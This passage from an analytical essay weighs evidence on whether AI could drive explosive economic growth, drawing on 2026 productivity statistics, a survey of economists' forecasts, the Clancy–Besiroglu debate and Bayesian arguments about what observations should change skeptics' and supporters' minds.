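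Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to expected growth. The Federal Reserve controls short-term rates and raises them to fight inflation. Mutikani (2026), in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, reports that the Fed's benchmark rate was between 3.75% and 4.00% in early November and that economists expected an increase in December, as the war with Iran pushed up prices. Heavy government borrowing, fear of default, and borrowing to build data centers can all raise long-term rates. Borrowing for data centers would show that companies expect profits, but not that the economy will grow 30% a year.

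The tracker uses ten-year inflation-linked bonds, which avoids some of these problems. An earlier version of the page graded real rates as neutral. By July the grade was mild, but the comment beside it still described rates as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution".

### Productivity since 2019

US productivity growth has picked up. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published these figures for output per hour, except for the first row, which is from Syverson's study of the earlier slowdown.

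| Period | Annual growth of output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualized | 3.6% |

The 3.6% figure received the most press coverage, but quarterly figures are volatile and the BLS often revises them. It had just raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a report in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, gives annual figures for 2024 and 2025 that show growth slowing since 2024 while AI systems improved rapidly.

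Annual productivity growth has averaged 0.7 percentage points higher since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. The recent average covers almost seven years and the earlier one covers twelve. If annual growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The earlier period also includes the financial crisis, and the later one began more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

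If the improvement is real, AI is one possible cause. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI appeared, productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software and other digital businesses, where AI ought to help first. But a small sector has little effect on national productivity growth. If it produces 6% of output and its productivity growth rises by five percentage points, national productivity growth rises by only 0.3 points.

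Weak hiring could also explain strong productivity growth. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked rose only 0.1%. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributes strong productivity to rising output, weak hiring and slow labor force growth, but adds that the lack of hiring may also be holding productivity back. If firms are meeting higher demand by working their existing staff harder, the gain will fade when they start hiring again.

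Weak hiring could itself be a result of AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tests this by comparing employment in occupations that AI affects a lot and those it affects less. The overall difference since ChatGPT's release is modest. It is clearer for workers aged 22 to 25, but they made up only 7.4% of the employees in the sample. So far, AI doesn't seem to have reduced hiring enough to explain why total hours have hardly grown.

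None of these figures is close to what explosive growth would require. If total hours stay constant, output can grow 30% a year only if output per hour also grows 30%. For the growth models, the important question is whether productivity growth keeps rising, and it fell from 2024 to 2026.

### Whether the warning would come in time

Supporters can object that ordinary statistics are no use for predicting a threshold. In the formula for free tasks, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, making half of the economy's tasks free raises output by only 35% in total. Making 90% free raises it 2.7-fold, and output becomes unlimited only when the last task is free. If the first half took 20 years, growth would rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year, roughly as it did in the 1990s. An economist who looked only at productivity would see a good decade or two and no sign of an explosion. The same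 problem arises with the feedback number $\Phi$ in Jones and Tonetti's model, because an economy with $\Phi$ slightly below the threshold of 1 looks much like one slightly above it for a long time.

Productivity growth could look normal until shortly before an explosion, so normal growth today is weak evidence against explosive growth in the 2040s. It is much stronger evidence against explosive growth by 2028. But forecasts of an explosion are also harder to support if current growth would look the same without one, because current growth then can't be evidence for them.

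Other statistics should move before output does. Before machines can replace most workers, somebody has to build the machines, the factories that make them and the power plants that run them. The Lab expects some kinds of capital to multiply before automation is extensive enough to raise output much. Orders for equipment and electricity generation should therefore rise first, and interest rates may move even earlier if investors expect the transformation. The July grades partly fit this order, because computing equipment, electricity and real rates were all graded mild while output was graded neutral.

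However, early indicators give more false alarms, because companies can overestimate a technology and spend heavily on it. Computing equipment has only recently regained the share of US business equipment that it had in the early 2000s. That earlier peak followed the dot-com boom and preceded a decade of slow productivity growth.

If an acceleration began in software, statistics on equipment and electricity use might give little warning of it. Better algorithms can run on chips that companies already own, so AI research could speed up a great deal without a matching rise in either. Explosive growth in total output would still need physical production, so both would have to rise first, but perhaps only by the year or two it takes to build a factory.

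If robots and AI were taking over the production of chips and computers, the network-adjusted capital share in electronics would have to climb toward 100%. An investment boom has a harder time pushing this share up, because manufacturers that hire more workers to fill more orders also pay more in wages. The share could still rise without any such automation if chip makers raised prices and kept the profit. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly.

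## What would change skeptics' minds

Many economists expect AI to become very capable within a few years and still forecast ordinary growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked four groups to predict the US economy in 2030 and 2050: 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, and only two of the 69 economists came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

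Each respondent made one forecast based on everything they believed and three more that assumed AI reached a particular level by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| AI progress by 2030 | Example of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
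| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| No assumption | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% forecast is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2% for the rest of this decade. The 3.5% forecast after rapid progress is below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts expected faster growth after rapid progress, with a median of 5.3% for the late 2040s, but no group's median was near 30%. At least a quarter of the AI experts expected 10% or more.

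Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also cited an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Some thought rapid AI progress could even reduce growth by causing unrest or putting many people out of work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

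Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. If AI surpassed people at most tasks in 2030, firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt it by the late 2040s. Yet the economists' growth forecast for that period is only 0.2 percentage points higher than their forecast for the late 2020s. Part of the reason is that they expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, while growth in labor productivity rises to 4%. But if more than half of adults are still working or looking for work, machines haven't replaced labor. These economists seem to believe that people will remain necessary even when machines can outperform them at most tasks. Supporters have to change that belief to change the economists' growth forecasts.

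### Why better test scores would persuade few of them

Karger and colleagues also measured what their respondents disagree about. They start from the total variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, and divide it in two:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \text{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$$

Here $Y$ is growth and $S$ is the AI scenario. The term $E[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)]$ measures how uncertain growth would remain if everyone knew which scenario was coming. The term $\text{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$ measures how much expected growth differs from one scenario to another. They then split each term into the uncertainty that individual forecasters report and the disagreement between forecasters. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, the shares are:

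| | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Among these economists, disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario is about 50 times larger than disagreement about how fast AI will improve. This is contrary to the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about the speed of AI progress.

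That ratio overstates how much they disagree about powerful AI. About two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may be disagreeing about trade policy or immigration. The rapid scenario contributes 5.6%, which is still far more than 0.3%. Respondents may also have imagined different AI systems when they read the same description. The calculation caps growth at 10%, so it captures little of any disagreement about 30% growth.

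The 0.3% is small partly because these economists expect AI to add little to growth. If an economist thinks rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to her overall forecast. If she thought it would add 27 points, the same change would add 3.5. People who all expect capable AI to cause explosive growth would disagree mainly about when it will arrive, so Cunningham's claim could hold for AI researchers but not for economists.

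In February 2026, another 54 economists from a standing panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Their median probability of rapid AI progress was 20%, twice that in the main survey, but their growth forecast was the same for the late 2020s (2.5%) and only half a point higher for the late 2040s (3.0%). This suggests that economists can consider rapid AI progress much more likely without raising their growth forecasts much. However, the two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison doesn't show how one person's forecast would change if they became more optimistic about AI.

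There is also a limit to how far progress in AI alone can raise a skeptic's estimate of explosive growth. Suppose a skeptic thinks sufficiently capable AI has a 14% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing explosive growth. The chance of AI-driven explosive growth is then 1.4%. If a company demonstrated such an AI tomorrow, the skeptic's estimate would rise to 10%, and only evidence about how the economy responds could raise it further.

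### What skeptics have said would count

The survey didn't ask respondents what would change their minds. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in June 2023, comes closer to an answer. It is between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of explosive growth. They assume AI that can do most or all human work, and ask whether growth would then run at ten or more times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu puts the probability at 65%, and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

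Clancy explains his doubt with the task-based model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applied to the work of inventing new technology. Ideas get harder to find, so every task takes 1% more work each year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced workers help with the rest, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. As Clancy notes, growth explodes in this model only if automation becomes much faster than it used to be, or if machines take over every task. He doesn't say which statistic would convince him that either had happened, but a rate of automation several times the historical one, in many industries at once, should.

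Clancy is clearer about what would not persuade him. He doesn't trust economic models outside the range of historical experience, so a better model shouldn't change his mind much. Explosive growth in a few industries shouldn't either, because he expects their products to become cheap and shrink as a share of GDP.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep automation slow. Much of what workers know isn't written down, so a robot might have to learn a job at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take months to grow and diseases take years to progress. New drugs need trials, new buildings need permits, and people may insist on human judges. In politics and advertising, rival AIs may cancel each other out. Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks together they probably would.

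Besiroglu replies that a company could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that better-designed experiments and simulations would save more time. Clancy calls this speculative, and it was in 2023, but it can be tested. If Besiroglu is right, the time from a drug's first human trial to its approval and the time it takes to build a factory should both fall sharply as AI improves. Clancy doesn't propose these tests, but they follow from his argument.

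Open Philanthropy also collected comments on Davidson's report from several economists. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that one of them, Ben Jones of Northwestern University, considered growth of 30% implausible. Jones points to farming, which rich countries have automated to an extraordinary degree since the nineteenth century without experiencing explosive growth.

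Another reviewer put the probability of explosive growth in output at about zero, even if AI could do every human task, but gave explosive growth in productivity about a 20% chance. The reviewer expects people whose wages double every seven years to work much less and to spend more on things like hand-spun suits, which people value partly because they are slow to make.

Unusually, this reviewer listed ways the argument could be wrong. If productivity rose by at least 20% a year in every product, there would be no slowly improving products for spending to shift toward. New kinds of products could keep growth high for a while, and people might never tire of some things, such as better health. When Davidson pressed the point, the reviewer allowed that productivity might rise 100-fold or even 1,000-fold before demand held it back, though over decades or centuries. At 30% a year, a 100-fold rise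 takes about 18 years. A probability of zero is hard to defend once someone accepts that demand could support a rise that large, because the only remaining question is how fast it would happen.

### From faster coding to more software

Before AI can raise GDP, it has to help firms produce more of what they sell. Software is a good place to look for this because programmers adopted AI early. In a hypothetical case, AI could raise the amount of code programmers write by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

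A skeptic would see the gap between those two figures as evidence of a weak link, since someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. Supporters could answer that 30% more finished software is a large gain from such a new tool, and that AI will soon take over the testing too.

As a rough calculation, suppose that releasing software takes coding and other work, that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and that AI has sped up only the coding. If a 180% rise in coding produced a 30% rise in releases, coding must have been about 36% of the job. Even if coding became instant and free, releases would rise only 56% from their original level, and any larger gain would have to come from speeding up the other work.

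It would therefore help to track code and releases together over several years. If releases start to catch up with code, AI is probably speeding up the rest of the job. If the amount of code keeps multiplying but releases don't, even people very impressed by AI programmers should lower their growth forecasts. Releases are an imperfect measure, though, because a company can release more software without making anything customers want.

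### How much an observation should count

An observation is strong evidence for explosive growth only if it would be unlikely without it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation, if explosive growth is coming})}{P(\text{observation, if it is not})}$$

Take a skeptic who gives explosive growth a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. New AI systems then break the records on a set of difficult tests. Suppose this was 80% likely if explosive growth is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. The odds rise by a third, and the probability goes from 5% to about 7%.

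Now suppose that the construction industry doubles its output in four years with fewer workers. This might have a 50% chance of happening by a given date if explosive growth is coming, but only a 5% chance otherwise. Seeing it would multiply the skeptic's odds of explosive growth by ten, raising their probability from 5% to about 34%. These numbers are only illustrations. The table also shows how the probability should change if the observation does not appear, and includes a supporter who starts at 50%.

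| Observation | Skeptic, starting at 5% | Supporter, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI breaks the test records | 7% | 57% |
| AI fails to break them | 3% | 33% |
| Construction doubles | 34% | 91% |
| Construction does not double | 3% | 34% |

New record scores on AI tests hardly change skeptics' views, because they are only weak evidence for explosive growth. A long stall in AI progress would be fairly strong evidence against explosive growth, since nearly everyone who predicts it also expects AI to keep improving.

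With these numbers, eight independent weak signals would count as much as one strong one. Eight benchmark records aren't independent, because the same few AI models usually set all of them. Writing down both probabilities before the result is known also helps, because afterward supporters can easily believe that the result was unlikely without an explosion, and skeptics that it was bound to happen anyway.

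### Who has to prove what

Much of the argument over the burden of proof is about the starting probability. Besiroglu thinks it should be fairly high, because growth has accelerated before and countries such as China and South Korea have grown by more than 10% a year. He therefore wants skeptics to produce a devastating objection. Skeptics who say a scarce material will limit growth should show that the economy needs it, that advanced technology couldn't replace it, and that no effort could raise the supply about tenfold. Those who rely on tasks that AI can't do should show that these make up roughly a quarter of all tasks.

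The reviewer who gave explosive growth a probability near zero would put the burden of proof on its supporters and take as the default the growth of 1% to 4% a year seen since about 1850. As an example of how extrapolation can mislead, the reviewer cited a daughter who tripled her weight in her first year and would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18 had she continued at that rate. Davidson replied that he had meant to compare the steady growth of the past 150 years with the acceleration of the past 10,000, not to make explosive growth the default.

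The record of steady growth deserves more weight because its data are far better. Rapid growth in China and South Korea isn't a close precedent, since both countries could copy existing technology from elsewhere. Each of Besiroglu's tests for a bottleneck is reasonable on its own, but they don't answer Clancy's argument that no single bottleneck has to be decisive. But Besiroglu is right that past accelerations rule out a starting probability near zero.

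Once both sides state their probability of explosive growth, they can easily calculate how strong the evidence must be to persuade a skeptic. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 5% needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 20%, the top of Clancy's range, needs evidence that is only four times as likely.

### Matching the evidence to the doubt

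Evidence that would persuade one skeptic may be irrelevant to another. In the table, "stated" means the skeptic named the condition, and "inferred" means it follows from the skeptic's argument.

| Doubt | Observation that would answer it | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't be able to do most work | AI and robots do unfamiliar jobs, including physical ones, as cheaply and reliably as people | Inferred |
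| Machines will take over tasks no faster than in the past | Many industries automate tasks several times faster than they used to | Stated |
| Small bottlenecks will add up | Drug trials, building permits and factory construction take a fraction of the time they take now | Inferred |
| Spending will shift to products that improve slowly | Productivity rises at least 20% a year in every product | Stated |
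| Richer people will work less | Total output keeps accelerating while working hours fall | Inferred |
| Growth models don't work outside past experience | Growth stays far above its historical range for several years | Inferred |

The survey by Karger and colleagues gives a number for the last row. The median economist saw a 10% chance that growth would average more than 4% a year in 2025–2029, and a 10% chance that it would average more than 5.5% if AI progressed rapidly. Five years of growth above 5.5% would therefore surprise many of these economists even if they had badly underestimated AI progress. That rate is less than a fifth of the threshold for explosive growth, so they could have good reason to change their models long before growth became explosive.

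Cheap, general-purpose robots would resolve more of these doubts than any other single invention. They would show that AI can do physical work and would allow faster automation in most industries, but they wouldn't shorten drug trials or create demand for goods people already have enough of.

### What should make supporters less confident

Erdil and Besiroglu list several unsettled questions, including how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks will limit production, and how much superhuman abilities would be worth. A surprising answer to any of these could weaken their case.

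The result most damaging to Besiroglu's theory would be economic growth still at 4% ten years after machines became able to do nearly all work for less than people cost. If that result had a 10% chance of happening when the theory is right and a 90% chance when it is wrong, his 65% confidence in the theory should fall to about 17%. Supporters who would remain just as confident should say what evidence would lower their confidence.

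In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argues that bottlenecks are more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, and that growth may surge when the last bottleneck disappears. This may be true, but slow growth can never count against the theory unless someone sets a date. Besiroglu comes close to setting one, since he expects the computing power needed to automate 90% of tasks to be available no more than a few decades after the power needed for the first 20%.

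That forecast depends on more computing power continuing to make new tasks possible. Besiroglu says that the computation used to train AI systems rose about 100-million-fold in the decade before the debate, though he also says it doubled every six months, which would be about a million-fold. Clancy points out that economic growth didn't accelerate over the same decade. That is weak evidence against Besiroglu, because most of those systems couldn't do anyone's job. But if computing power rose another thousandfold and robots still couldn't clean a hotel room, supporters would have to give up the idea that more computing power is nearly enough by itself.

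### Whether to wait for GDP

Clancy ended the debate by suggesting that the two meet again once GDP per person has tripled. That would take 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%. In the faster case, most chances to prepare will have passed by the time they meet.

How much warning GDP gives depends on how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose growth starts at 2.5% and the growth rate rises by half every year, to 3.75% after one year and 5.6% after two. A skeptic waits until average growth over five years exceeds 5.5%. This happens in year four, when annual growth is already almost 13%. Annual growth passes 30% in year seven, so if the statistics take a year to appear, the skeptic has two years' notice. If the growth rate rises by only a tenth every year, the five-year average passes 5.5% in year 11, and annual growth doesn't pass 30% until year 27. Waiting for GDP data is fairly safe in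 the slow case, but in the fast case it leaves less time than governments usually take to pass and carry out a major law.

A skeptic can support preparing for explosive growth without believing it will happen. A measure that costs $1 billion today and would save $50 billion if explosive growth occurred is worth taking at any probability above 2%. Expensive or irreversible measures would do real harm if growth stayed ordinary, so anyone who proposes them needs stronger evidence.

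The economists in the survey already support some precautions. About 72% favor retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and 62% favor more generous unemployment insurance. Several worried that rapid AI progress would overwhelm such programs, because AI might advance faster than people could retrain. Only 37% support a universal basic income. Some expect one to become inevitable after rapid progress, which would mean designing it during the disruption. Officials could work out now, at very little cost, how to pay for such a program and who would administer it. They could then wait to decide whether to adopt it until unemployment or growth passes a level they have announced beforehand.
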